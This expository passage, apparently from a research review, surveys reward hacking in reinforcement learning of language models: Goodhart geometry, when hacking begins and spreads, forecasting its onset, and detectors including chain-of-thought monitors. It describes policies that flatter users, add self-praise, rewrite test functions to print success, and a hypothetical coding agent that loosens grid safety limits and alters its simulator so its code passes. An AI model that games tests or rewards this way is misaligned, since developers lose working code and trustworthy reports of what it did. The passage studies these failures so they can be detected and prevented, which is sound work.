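*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric explanation for why gold reward can rise and then fall. It studies Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and receives a reward for each choice. A policy's occupancy measure lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Multiplying these frequencies by the corresponding rewards and adding the results gives the policy's expected total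 reward.

Each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of occupancy measures, the direction in which total reward rises fastest. The angle between two rewards is the angle between their directions, ignoring any components that no policy can affect. At 0°, the two rewards rank all policies identically. At any angle below 90°, a step in the proxy's direction also raises gold reward, in proportion to the cosine of the angle. At 60°, gold reward rises half as fast as it would if the policy followed gold reward directly.

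But the policy can't keep moving in that direction, because the achievable occupancy measures form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners correspond to policies that never randomise. When the policy reaches a face, it has to turn and follow the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower gold reward.

For example, suppose a policy answers one arithmetic prompt and one request for feedback. It can check its arithmetic or not, and it can flatter the user or not. Gold reward is 1 for checking and −0.5 for flattery. The proxy also gives 1 for checking, but it gives +0.5 for flattery, so the two rewards, written as two-dimensional vectors, are 53° apart. The policy starts by checking half the time and flattering half the time, then moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

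| Point on the path | Checks arithmetic | Flatters | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Reaches the boundary | 100% | 75% | 1.38 | 0.63 |
| End | 100% | 100% | 1.50 | 0.50 |

The policy flatters more from the start, but at first the benefit of extra checking outweighs the harm from flattery. Once it always checks, it can raise the proxy only by flattering more, so gold reward falls. A proxy that gave −0.1 for flattery would be only 21° from gold, and gold reward would rise to its maximum of 1.

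Proxy reward also rises more slowly after the turn, gaining 0.5 per unit of distance instead of 1.12. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this rate never increases along the steepest path, and use that result to build a rule for stopping early. At each turn, gold reward may start to fall, and the risk is greater when the two rewards are further apart.

They tested how often gold reward falls in small simulated environments, including grid worlds, random processes and decision trees. In each one they drew a random gold reward and a second random reward, then mixed them in ten proportions to make proxies at increasing angles from gold. Gold reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,400 experiments. That percentage depends on the mix of environments and angles, so it is not an estimate for language models. Practical training methods also follow the steepest path only roughly. But the example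 shows that gold reward can fall without random noise, deception or a sudden change in how the proxy works.

### When two rewards cannot diverge

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask which proxies would be safe under any amount of optimisation. They call a pair of rewards hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise one reward while lowering the other. If no switch does this, raising the proxy can never lower gold reward.

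In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point of gold reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom is safe as long as the robot makes a fixed choice about each room. Although this proxy leaves out the kitchen, it never gives a worse set of rooms a higher score than a better one.

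This safety disappears if the robot can randomise. Cleaning only the attic, and only half of the time, earns 0.5 on both measures. Always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on gold, so the two measures rank these policies in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If a policy can assign any probabilities to its actions, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Geometrically, two non-constant rewards must point in exactly the same direction, since at any other angle some small change of policy raises one and lowers the other. This remains true even among policies that score nearly the maximum on the proxy. If the policies are limited to a finite list, there is always some pair of non-identical rewards that is unhackable, as the robot example suggests.

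Language models sample their words, so for practical purposes every learned reward is hackable. But knowing this doesn't help much in predicting what will happen in a particular run. The definition also counts cases where a policy with a low proxy score has a high gold reward, even if training would never produce a policy close to it. Skalse and colleagues describe the definition as arguably too strict, and note that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. In earlier experiments by Pan and colleagues, which they cite, reward hacking appeared in five of nine environments with deliberately flawed proxies.

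### How far gold reward can fall

Independent noise, even with heavy tails, does not push gold reward below its starting level. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes conditions under which very strong optimisation leaves it much lower. The paper considers an agent that knows its environment perfectly and chooses the policy that maximises a fixed proxy, which depends only on outcomes and not on the actions that led to them.

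An agent that acts at random achieves little and does little harm. A highly capable agent that maximises an arbitrary reward may rearrange the world in ways nobody wants. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a safety threshold set between the values of these two outcomes. In one of their examples, a coding agent runs an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes.

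Their main theorem gives a minimum for the amount of information about the true reward that a safe proxy must contain:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D(V ‖ v)

Here V is the safety threshold, and v is approximately the value of maximising an unrelated reward. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between a coin that lands heads with probability V and one that does so with probability v. The term p is the greatest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one specified outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. When p is small, the proxy has to identify many safe outcomes, because most of them will be unattainable.

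With V = 0.5 and v = 0.01, D is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, a safe proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A preference label carries at most one bit, so the proxy needs at least 2.3 million comparisons, which is a lot but not impossible. Marklund and colleagues argue that the real requirement is far larger, because describing a single outcome for a coding agent could take terabytes and a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. How strong the argument is depends on these quantities, which nobody has measured.

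The theorem also assumes that the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other, but reward models are useful because they generalise. A second theorem allows groups of similar outcomes to share a reward and gives a bound of the same form. Marklund and colleagues expect this bound to be about as demanding as the first, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

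The paper also proves a much more favourable result for weak optimisation, called Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, for any positive information limit, however small, some proxy within that limit improves on the starting point if the agent optimises it gently enough. Together the two results give a rise followed by a fall, like the measured curves, although they don't determine where the peak lies.

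### Updates that push the wrong way

These accounts describe averages over many outputs, but training works on a few responses at a time. If the proxy scores a bad response above the group average, that response gets a positive advantage when it should get a negative one, and the update reinforces it.

Such errors are common even when training is going well. In the noise example above, with variances of 1 and 1/3, the correlation between proxy and gold is 0.87. If both are normally distributed, the two advantages have opposite signs for one response in six. Gold reward still rises steadily because the errors mostly affect responses close to the average, where the advantages are small.

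As a simplified example, suppose four responses have gold advantages of +2, +1, −1 and −2, and each update changes a response's probability in proportion to its proxy advantage. To find how the average gold reward changes, multiply each response's gold advantage by its proxy advantage and add the four products. The change is proportional to this sum.

| Proxy advantages | Responses with the wrong sign | Sum of products | Gold reward |
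|---|---|---|---|
| +2, −1, +1, −2 | 2 of 4 | +6 | Rises |
| +1, −2, +2, −1 | 2 of 4 | 0 | Stays level |
| +1, −3, +3, −1 | 2 of 4 | −2 | Falls |

All three updates push the same two responses in the wrong direction. In the first update, the correct pushes are larger, so they outweigh the errors in the average. In the last, the errors outweigh the correct pushes. The harm therefore depends on the size of the errors as well as the share of wrong signs.

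Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Advantage Sign Robustness*, measured sign errors during training. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts with a variant of GRPO, and used a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. The share of responses whose proxy and gold advantages had opposite signs grew as training went on. The proxy's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell towards 50%, the level of chance. Gold reward peaked at a KL of about 100 and then collapsed, while proxy reward kept rising.

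Ono and colleagues tested whether the errors contribute to the collapse by changing how much weight each response got. They calculated how far the final layer of the reward model would have to change to reverse the sign of a response's advantage, then gave little or even negative weight to responses whose sign would flip easily. This kept the sign-error rate substantially lower and the proxy's accuracy at around 60%. The gold model rated the resulting summaries above human-written ones 60% of the time, compared with 21% after ordinary training.

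This supports the idea that sign errors drive the decline, but the reweighted policy also stayed much closer to its starting point, which could explain some of the improvement. Reweighting made no clear difference with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same task (66% against 67%). In the Pythia model, gold reward collapsed under both methods when the KL penalty was very small.

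## How a shortcut spreads through a policy, and what sets the date of onset

When an update reinforces a shortcut that the proxy overrates, the next batch contains slightly more of it. The next update then has more examples to reinforce, so the growth compounds. The shortcut becomes visible sooner if it was more common at the start or grows faster. Its growth rate depends largely on how much more proxy reward it receives than an honest attempt.

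### A shortcut with constant growth

The simplest model follows the odds of the shortcut, meaning the share of outputs that use it divided by the share that don't. Suppose 0.1% of outputs use it at first and each update multiplies the odds by 1.05. If p₀ is the initial share, the number of updates needed to reach a share p is:

steps = [log(p/(1 − p)) − log(p₀/(1 − p₀))] / log 1.05

To illustrate the effect on gold reward with invented numbers, suppose the shortcut earns a proxy reward of 1 and a gold reward of 0. Honest outputs earn equal proxy and gold rewards, which start at 0.30 and improve by 0.5% a step.

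| Step | Outputs using the shortcut | Average quality of honest outputs | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 81 | 5% | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| 97 | 10% | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| 119 | 25% | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| 142 | 50% | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| 202 | 95% | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

Gold reward peaks near step 97, when about 10% of outputs use the shortcut. Each step improves the honest outputs by 0.5% but also replaces some of them with shortcuts. The fraction replaced is about 4.9% (the log of 1.05) times the shortcut's current share. The two effects cancel when that share is 0.5/4.9, or about 10%. When half the outputs use the shortcut, gold reward has fallen back to its starting value. A developer who dates the onset at a 50% hack rate would place it 45 steps after the peak.

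The initial share has little effect on the dates because it enters the formula through a logarithm. Halving it to 0.05% delays every date by only 14 steps, while halving the growth rate, to a factor of about 1.025, moves the 50% mark from step 142 to step 280.

### How policy-gradient updates differ

In the model, training reweights behaviours the policy already has. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a policy for which this is nearly true. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, with about equal probability. "Alice" answered correctly on prompts labelled A and refused on prompts labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. They then ran reinforcement learning on A prompts only, rewarding correct answers regardless of the character's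 name.

The policy came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on the same questions rose from 40% to 63% with A prompts and fell from 40% to zero with B prompts. The policy could still answer the questions, but training had selected Alice, the character that refused to answer them on B prompts. An ordinary model is not a clean mixture of characters, so training may also change the behaviours themselves.

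In practice the odds don't grow by a constant factor, because a rare behaviour seldom appears in a batch and so updates seldom reinforce it. In Barzdukas and colleagues' analysis of plain gradient ascent on the weights of a mixture, each behaviour's logit (the number that sets its weight) moves in proportion to its current share. With two behaviours, the log of the odds then changes in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the rare behaviour's share, so it changes very slowly when p is small. The odds do grow by a constant factor under the natural gradient, a method that corrects each step for how much it changes the policy's probabilities.

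*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the equivalent rule for GRPO. If one behaviour always earns the reward and the other never does, the rewarded behaviour's log-odds change in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), where p is its share. They therefore change about 16 times as fast at a share of 50% as at 0.1%. Rarity slows growth less than under plain gradient ascent because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives a lone success a large advantage. The table applies both rules to a shortcut that starts at 0.1%, with the speed of the GRPO rule set so that both reach 50% at the same step.

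| Outputs using the shortcut | Step with constant growth | Step with the GRPO rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47 | 97 |
| 5% | 81 | 123 |
| 25% | 119 | 136 |
| 50% | 142 | 142 |
| 95% | 202 | 160 |

Under the GRPO rule, the shortcut stays rare for longer, then takes 19 steps instead of 60 to go from 5% to 50%. The rule applies to one prompt at a time and averages over random variation in sampling, so it may not match a network in which thousands of prompts share parameters. But slow starts also occur in ordinary training. In *Predictable GRPO*, Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026) found that reward curves on mathematics problems begin with a slow phase that a simple exponential approach to a plateau can't reproduce. They attribute it to momentum in the optimiser, which carries part of each update into the next.

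Growth also slows if honest outputs improve, because the shortcut's lead in reward shrinks. If several shortcuts earn the same reward, the one that is most common at the start tends to dominate. Barzdukas et al. and Rad et al. each prove a version of this result for their simplified models. A behaviour with a share of exactly zero never grows, because there is nothing to reinforce.

Chance affects when a very rare behaviour starts to grow. A shortcut that makes up 0.1% of outputs has only a 23% chance of appearing in a batch of 256, so two runs with identical settings may begin reinforcing it at different times.

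### Why some shortcuts appear sooner than others

CHERRL, the environment that adds a known bonus to an AI judge's clean score, allows a direct comparison between shortcuts. Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on VerInstruct, which tests instruction following, and HealthBench, which tests answers to medical questions. They tested four features on each task, one per run, and six of the eight runs produced reward hacking. They dated the onset of hacking to the point where the proxy-gold gap and the feature's share of high-scoring outputs had both crossed chosen thresholds.

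| Task | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone (blessing phrases) | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Tone (blessing phrases) | None | – |
| HealthBench | Format | None | – |

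The odds ratio is the odds of finding the feature in a successful response (one with a clean score above 0.5) divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one, calculated over the first 60 steps, before any hacking. If 20% of successful responses and 30% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the odds are 0.25 and 0.43, and the ratio is 0.58. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in successful responses.

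Features with higher ratios generally led to earlier hacking. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the clean score also reinforces features that accompany good work. If a feature accompanies poor work, the lower clean score offsets part of the bonus. For example, if responses with self-praise have clean scores 0.2 lower on average, a bonus of 0.5 gives them a net lead of 0.3.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin because there are only six runs and the pattern weakens when the bonus changes. Wang and colleagues repeated two settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, and say that the relationship held throughout. But at both bonus sizes, the word feature on HealthBench led to much earlier hacking than the format feature on VerInstruct, even though its odds ratio was lower. With a bonus of 0.3, hacking began at step 133 for the word feature (odds ratio 0.79) and at step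 316 for the format feature (0.88). The settings also differ in task, which may matter more than the odds ratio.

Wang and colleagues think the two runs showed no hacking because the policy rarely produced the rewarded features. Medical answers seldom have the rewarded format, and instruction-following answers seldom end in a blessing, so the policy had few chances to learn that these features increase the reward. They expect that longer training would eventually produce hacking in both cases, but they didn't test this.

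After onset, the shortcut spread quickly in five of the six runs, with use of the feature rising by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. It spread more slowly in the VerInstruct run where the feature was a rigid three-part format. To find out why, Wang and colleagues prompted the untrained Qwen3-4B to produce each feature. It succeeded in 95% to 100% of attempts for the word, tone and self-praise features, but only 66% for format. They conclude that a shortcut spreads slowly if it is hard for the model to produce, although only one slow run supports this.

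The word feature on HealthBench spread much faster than the format feature. Among high-scoring outputs, the format feature took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, so its odds grew by 0.4% a step. The word feature went from 20% to 60% in 18 steps, so its odds grew by about 10% a step.

A larger bonus made hacking start earlier, though less than proportionally. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the onset from step 133 to step 70 for the word feature on HealthBench, and from step 316 to step 262 for the format feature on VerInstruct. The format feature still took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% at every bonus size. The bonus probably matters so little partly because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which also grows with the bonus.

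### Forecasting the onset from the training recipe

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) argues that reward hacking is a problem of training dynamics as well as of badly specified rewards. If so, the onset of hacking should be predictable from a run's setup. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, tried to predict it using 325 training runs on LeetCode programming problems. The runs covered 33 recipes, or combinations of starting model, prompt order, learning rate and other settings. *SimHack* defines the onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled outputs are hacks.

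Most runs had a loophole in the testing procedure. The prompt identified run_tests() as the function that would evaluate the solution but didn't include its code, so the policy could write its own version that passed anything. In a second set of runs, the policy could earn full reward by hard-coding the answers to the examples in the prompt.

A policy that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach the onset sooner. Similarly, in the hard-coding runs, wrong programs that happened to pass the visible examples were fairly common at first and obvious hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominated. This fits the odds model, in which a modest difference in growth rate can outweigh a large difference in initial share.

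SimHack, the simulator that Deng and colleagues built, tracks how likely each prompt is to produce a correct solution, a hack or something else. Each simulated step goes as follows:

1. Draw the recipe's number of responses for each prompt in the batch, using the prompt's current probabilities.
2. Standardise the rewards within each prompt's group, as GRPO does.
3. Use the results to update the log-odds of a correct solution and of a hack, relative to "something else", for every prompt, including those outside the batch.

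If Δ is the change in a prompt's log-odds since the start of training, the update without momentum is:

new Δ = (1 + ηA)Δ + ηb

Here η is the learning rate. A strengthens or weakens the change so far, and b adds a new change. Both depend on the responses drawn in that batch and on fitted values for how strongly each prompt influences the others. If A were zero and ηb were always 0.049, the odds of a hack against "something else" would grow by 5% a step, as in the constant-growth model.

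Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then forecast the onset for eight recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model. They ran each recipe ten times. The forecast of the median onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% when predicting the median of five real runs from the other five runs of the same recipe. The simulator also ranked the recipes more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between forecast and observed onsets, compared with 0.67 for predictions from five real runs.

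A simulator can predict the onset of hacking better than real runs do, but only because runs of the same recipe start hacking at such different steps. In one recipe, the prompts on which the initial policy hacked most came last. The median onset of five runs differed from the median of the other five by 45% on average. A single run that reaches step 500 without hacking is therefore weak evidence that the next run will too.

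The average errors slightly overstate the accuracy of both methods, because both had an error of exactly zero for the recipe with the lowest learning rate. This is probably because Deng and colleagues record the last step as the onset when a run never reaches 50%, which would have given every run of that recipe the same date. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. The simulator was also hardly better than five real runs at forecasting the earliest fifth of onsets, which matter most to a developer deciding how long it is safe to train.

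More responses per prompt led to earlier hacking. Deng and colleagues point out that a larger sample is more likely to include a rare hack. Standardising the rewards may strengthen this effect. If one response in a group of 16 succeeds by hacking and the rest fail, its advantage is +3.9, while in a group of 64 it is +7.9. The larger group is four times as likely to contain such a hack, but each response counts for a quarter as much in the average. These two differences cancel, so the larger advantage makes the expected push towards hacking about twice as strong.

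This seems to conflict with Ghosh and colleagues, who predict that group size barely changes the average reward curve and found this on mathematics problems. But their model approximates training around the final level of reward and does not cover a behaviour so rare that most groups contain no example of it.

Prompt order also affected onset, and starting with the easiest problems led to earlier hacking than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this leaves the hard problems until late in training, where few correct solutions compete with the hacks. They then used the simulator to choose four orders from a set designed to delay hacking, and tested them in real runs. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders, and the policy solved slightly more problems honestly before hacking began.

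All these forecasts use the same pool of problems as the fitted runs. Hacking may spread less readily between prompts in other settings. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that reinforcement learning produced less hacking than expected in an environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models, which Deng and colleagues also used, tend not to carry hacking over from one coding problem to another. The run_tests() loophole may have spread more easily because the same trick works on every problem.

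### Attempts, retreat and rebound

The hack rate does not always rise steadily. Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, gave two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, permission to rewrite the test function for medium and hard LeetCode problems. Nothing in the prompt suggested doing so. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing all the tests. With both models, and across five random seeds, training went through three phases:

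1. **Attempts, steps 0 to 10.** Many outputs rewrote the tests from the very first step, but they wrote real checks that their own solutions then failed.
2. **Retreat, steps 10 to 25.** The failed rewrites earned little, so they became less common and the policy mostly tried to solve the problems. It seldom succeeded.
3. **Rebound, from step 25.** The policy began to replace the tests with statements that simply print a success message. These rewrites soon dominated.

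By the end, Phi-4-mini rewrote the tests on 99.9% of new problems when it could, and solved only 1.2% of them when it couldn't.

Wu and Tang traced the rebound to a shortage of reward from legitimate solutions. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept finding legitimate solutions and never rebounded, while Llama, which solved fewer, still rebounded. They also limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, from 50 down to 10, and lower limits made the retreat shorter. This is good evidence that the date of onset depends on how much reward legitimate solutions bring, because the limit did not change the loophole.

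They suggest that the policy also learned what a passing output looks like from its honest attempts while hacking was in decline, which made its later hacks more effective. A simpler account is that there were two shortcuts. Rewrites with real checks were common but received little reward, so they declined from the start, while rewrites that always passed were rare but received high reward, so they grew steadily and became noticeable only around step 25. The total number of rewrites would then fall and later rise, although neither kind changed direction. Counting the two kinds separately from the first step would help to decide between these accounts.

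In these runs, anyone reading the outputs at step 5 would have seen the policy tampering with its tests, about 20 steps before the tampering began to earn reward. But the number of attempts then fell, which could easily have looked like recovery. Counting only successful hacks would have given much less warning, because the count stayed low until the rebound began.

### Gradual and sudden changes

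In 2022 Pan and colleagues reported much more abrupt changes. They compared reinforcement learning agents that differed in model size, action resolution, observation noise and training time. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. At certain levels of capability, the agents' behaviour changed qualitatively and true reward dropped sharply.

Such a threshold mainly separates one agent from another, and doesn't imply a sudden jump within a single run. Suppose four policies each start with the shortcut in 0.1% of their outputs and train for 150 steps, with the odds of the shortcut growing by 3%, 4%, 5% and 6% a step. They finish with it in 8%, 26%, 60% and 86% of their outputs. Someone who saw only the finished policies might conclude that hacking appears abruptly between the second and the third, although it rose smoothly in all four. A clean run with a small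 model is therefore weak evidence that a larger model won't hack, but the larger model's own run may still give a warning.

The warning a smooth rise gives depends on its speed and on how often developers check. Checking every 50 steps would measure the format feature on VerInstruct two or three times as it rose from 20% to 30%. The same schedule could miss the word feature's entire rise from 20% to 60% on HealthBench, and it would be useless for the arithmetic run discussed later, which collapsed within five steps.

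Catching a shortcut while it is still rare takes a large sample. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one example, a developer has to read about 60 outputs if 5% of outputs contain the shortcut, 300 if 1% do, and 3,000 if 0.1% do. In the constant-growth example, reading 300 outputs at every step would probably reveal the shortcut by about step 47, 50 steps before gold reward peaks. This assumes that the reader recognises the shortcut on sight, which is easy for a rewritten test function but harder for a friendly closing phrase, because the phrase looks harmless until it turns up in most answers.

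## How onset and lead time are defined and computed

Lead time is the number of training steps between when a warning signal appears and when the harm becomes visible. Researchers choose how to define both points, so the same signal in the same run can look like an early or a late warning depending on their choices.

### The calculation

Measuring a lead time takes six steps:

1. Choose the harmful event, such as hacks making up half of all outputs.
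2. Choose the warning signal, such as a probe's average score or the length of the outputs.
3. Set a threshold for each.
4. Choose a smoothing rule, so that a single noisy measurement doesn't count as a crossing.
5. Choose the checkpoint interval, which is the number of training steps between measurements.
6. Find the step at which each curve first crosses its threshold, and subtract:

lead time = step of the event − step of the signal

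The lead is positive if the signal crosses its threshold before the hack rate reaches 50%, and negative if it crosses afterwards. For example, if the signal crosses at step 105 and the hack rate reaches 50% at step 142, the lead is 37 steps.

Checkpoint spacing can change the measured lead a great deal. If the researcher measures both curves every 50 steps, both crossings appear at step 150 and the lead is zero. If the researcher logs the signal at every step but measures the hack rate only every 50, the lead is 45 steps. On average, this mismatch adds about half a checkpoint interval to the lead. Smoothing only the hack rate also lengthens the lead. An average over the latest 21 steps lags a steadily rising curve by 10 steps, so it adds 10 steps of apparent warning.

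*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) selects checkpoints by reward instead of by step. Its rule moves forward through a run until the reward is a set amount higher than at the last selected checkpoint. According to the paper, this can miss intermediate reward levels when a run has few saved checkpoints. The rule suits the paper's purpose of following behaviour as reward rises, but it would suit measuring lead times less well. It selects no checkpoints while reward is flat, so any change during a plateau would be dated to the next rise in reward.

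### One signal, five events

The constant-growth example from the previous section shows how much the choice of event matters. In that example, the odds of a shortcut grow by 5% a step. Suppose a signal crosses its threshold at step 105.

| Event | Step (approx.) | Lead of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy-gold gap reaches 0.08 | 92 | −13 |
| Gold reward peaks | 97 | −8 |
| Gold reward falls 5% below its peak and stays there | 117 | +12 |
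| Hack rate is at least 25% on two successive checks | 119 | +14 |
| Hack rate reaches 50% | 142 | +37 |

The gold peak is the natural event for deciding when to stop, but it is hard to locate because the curve is flat near the top. In this example, gold reward stays within 1% of its maximum from step 87 to step 106, so a noisy evaluation could put the peak anywhere in that range and the lead anywhere from −18 to +1. A lasting fall in gold reward is easier to detect, but it comes later, so using it as the onset increases every signal's lead time.

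A threshold on the gap between proxy and gold reward can place onset too early. Noise alone produces some gap, so the gap may cross a low threshold while gold reward still has a long way to rise.

Onsets defined by hack rate are the easiest to interpret because the rate counts outputs that hack. Beigi and colleagues require a rate of at least 25% on two successive evaluations, while Deng and colleagues use the first step at which the rate reaches 50%. Requiring a second evaluation protects against a chance result but delays confirmation of the onset. If hacks replace good solutions, both thresholds are likely to be reached well after gold reward peaks. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, a signal came about 40 steps before sustained hacking but about 24 steps after gold reward had peaked.

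Onset could also be defined as a collapse in the correlation between proxy and gold reward. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracks this correlation over a moving window while GRPO trains a model on legal reasoning. The correlation stayed near zero and often fell below it, so no single crossing marked the onset. Gold reward did not give a clear onset either. Accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% at step 15 to 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, in a run of 476 steps. If accuracy ever peaked, it did so by step 15, and a signal measured at the same checkpoints could not have appeared before then.

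### How CHERRL dates the start of hacking

The procedure that Wang and colleagues used to date the onsets in CHERRL, their environment with a planted bonus, shows how far an onset depends on the thresholds:

1. At each training step, average the difference between the proxy and clean scores over all sampled outputs.
2. Take the outputs with a proxy score of at least 0.99 and use fixed text-matching rules to find the share that contain the feature. Skip this measurement if there are fewer than 20 such outputs.
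3. Smooth both series by averaging each step with the two before it and the two after it.
4. Find the first step at which the smoothed gap and the smoothed share both meet their thresholds.
5. Do this for every combination of three gap thresholds (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four share thresholds (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%), which gives 12 candidate onsets.
6. Report the commonest candidate as the onset, taking the earlier step in a tie. Report the earliest and latest candidates as an interval.

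With the main runs' bonus of 0.5, a gap of 0.08 means that 16% of outputs earned it.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 | 91–95 | 4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 6 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 11 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 14 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 46 |
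| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 142 |

A lead time means little if it is shorter than the range of onsets that the different threshold pairs give. For the word feature on HealthBench, a signal at step 71 would come 20 to 24 steps before the onset, depending on which of the 12 threshold pairs is used. For the format feature on VerInstruct, a signal at step 350 would come 49 steps after the reported onset but 93 steps before the onset given by the strictest pair. Wang and colleagues explain that the format feature emerged gradually, and that some VerInstruct answers contained the rewarded words before they became a stable shortcut.

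The reported onset is the most common candidate date, and in five of the six runs it is also the earliest. This is probably because the rule for ties picks the earliest date. If the gap always crosses its threshold after the share does, only the gap threshold affects the onset, so three candidate dates tie with four votes each. If the share always crosses last, four dates tie with three votes each. Choosing an early onset is cautious for testing warnings because it shortens the measured lead of every signal.

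Fixed thresholds can also create differences between runs. In the VerInstruct format runs, the onset came earlier with larger bonuses, but on a separate, more heavily smoothed measure, the feature reached 20% of high-scoring outputs at about step 170 whatever the bonus. The gap threshold may partly explain the earlier onset, because fewer outputs need to earn a larger bonus for the gap to reach it. If the threshold stayed at 0.08, 27% of outputs had to earn a bonus of 0.3 to reach it, but only 8% had to earn a bonus of 1.0.

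As a further check, five authors labelled the shortcut as absent, weak or dominant in 120 responses from four of the runs, without knowing which training step each response came from. All five agreed on 85 responses, and only one response received both "absent" and "dominant" labels. People can therefore agree on whether a shortcut is visible in a response, but this doesn't test whether the procedure puts the onset at the right step.

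### Finding the onset in a finished log

Wang and colleagues used these dates to test whether a language model agent could find the onset from training logs. Their Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA) receives the prompts, outputs, grading rubrics and total scores at each step, but not the clean scores or the bonuses. It compares early and late outputs, hypothesises what has changed, and counts the suspected feature at different steps, writing Python code if necessary. It then narrows the range of steps until it can identify the onset. If the evidence supports no hypothesis, it ends without an alert.

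They scored each answer by point error, which is the distance from the reported onset, and by interval error, which is the distance from the nearest end of the interval, or zero if the answer falls inside. The comparison included Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running on several models, and two simpler monitors that read the policy's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) one training step at a time.

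| Detector | Total point error (steps) | Total interval error (steps) | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 of 6 |
| Chain-of-thought monitor | 217 (3 runs) | 172 (3 runs) | 3 of 6 |
| Chain-of-thought monitor with scores | 300 (3 runs) | 255 (3 runs) | 3 of 6 |

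RHDA's point errors total 120 steps, and 82 of those come from the format run, where it chose step 383 and the reported onset was 301. Step 383 is still well inside the interval. Its other five answers were off by about 8 steps on average. Claude Code did worse with the same Qwen model, so RHDA's tools and search procedure seem to matter as well as the model.

RHDA can date the onset of hacking accurately and still misidentify the cause. A version with a different Qwen model dated the onset in the HealthBench self-praise run to within one step but attributed the hacking to a formatting template. A developer who acted on that explanation would have fixed the wrong part of the reward.

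The two chain-of-thought monitors, only one of which saw the scores, read three examples from each of 16 evenly spaced steps and did not compare steps with one another. Both missed all three HealthBench runs. If 20% of outputs contain a shortcut, three examples have a 49% chance of including one. Seeing the scores did not help. On the VerInstruct self-praise run, the monitor without scores raised its alarm at step 332, which is 146 steps before the reported onset. This is more likely noise than an early warning, because when Wang and colleagues repeated the test on four runs, this monitor's answers for the same run typically varied by about 160 steps, compared with about 8 for RHDA.

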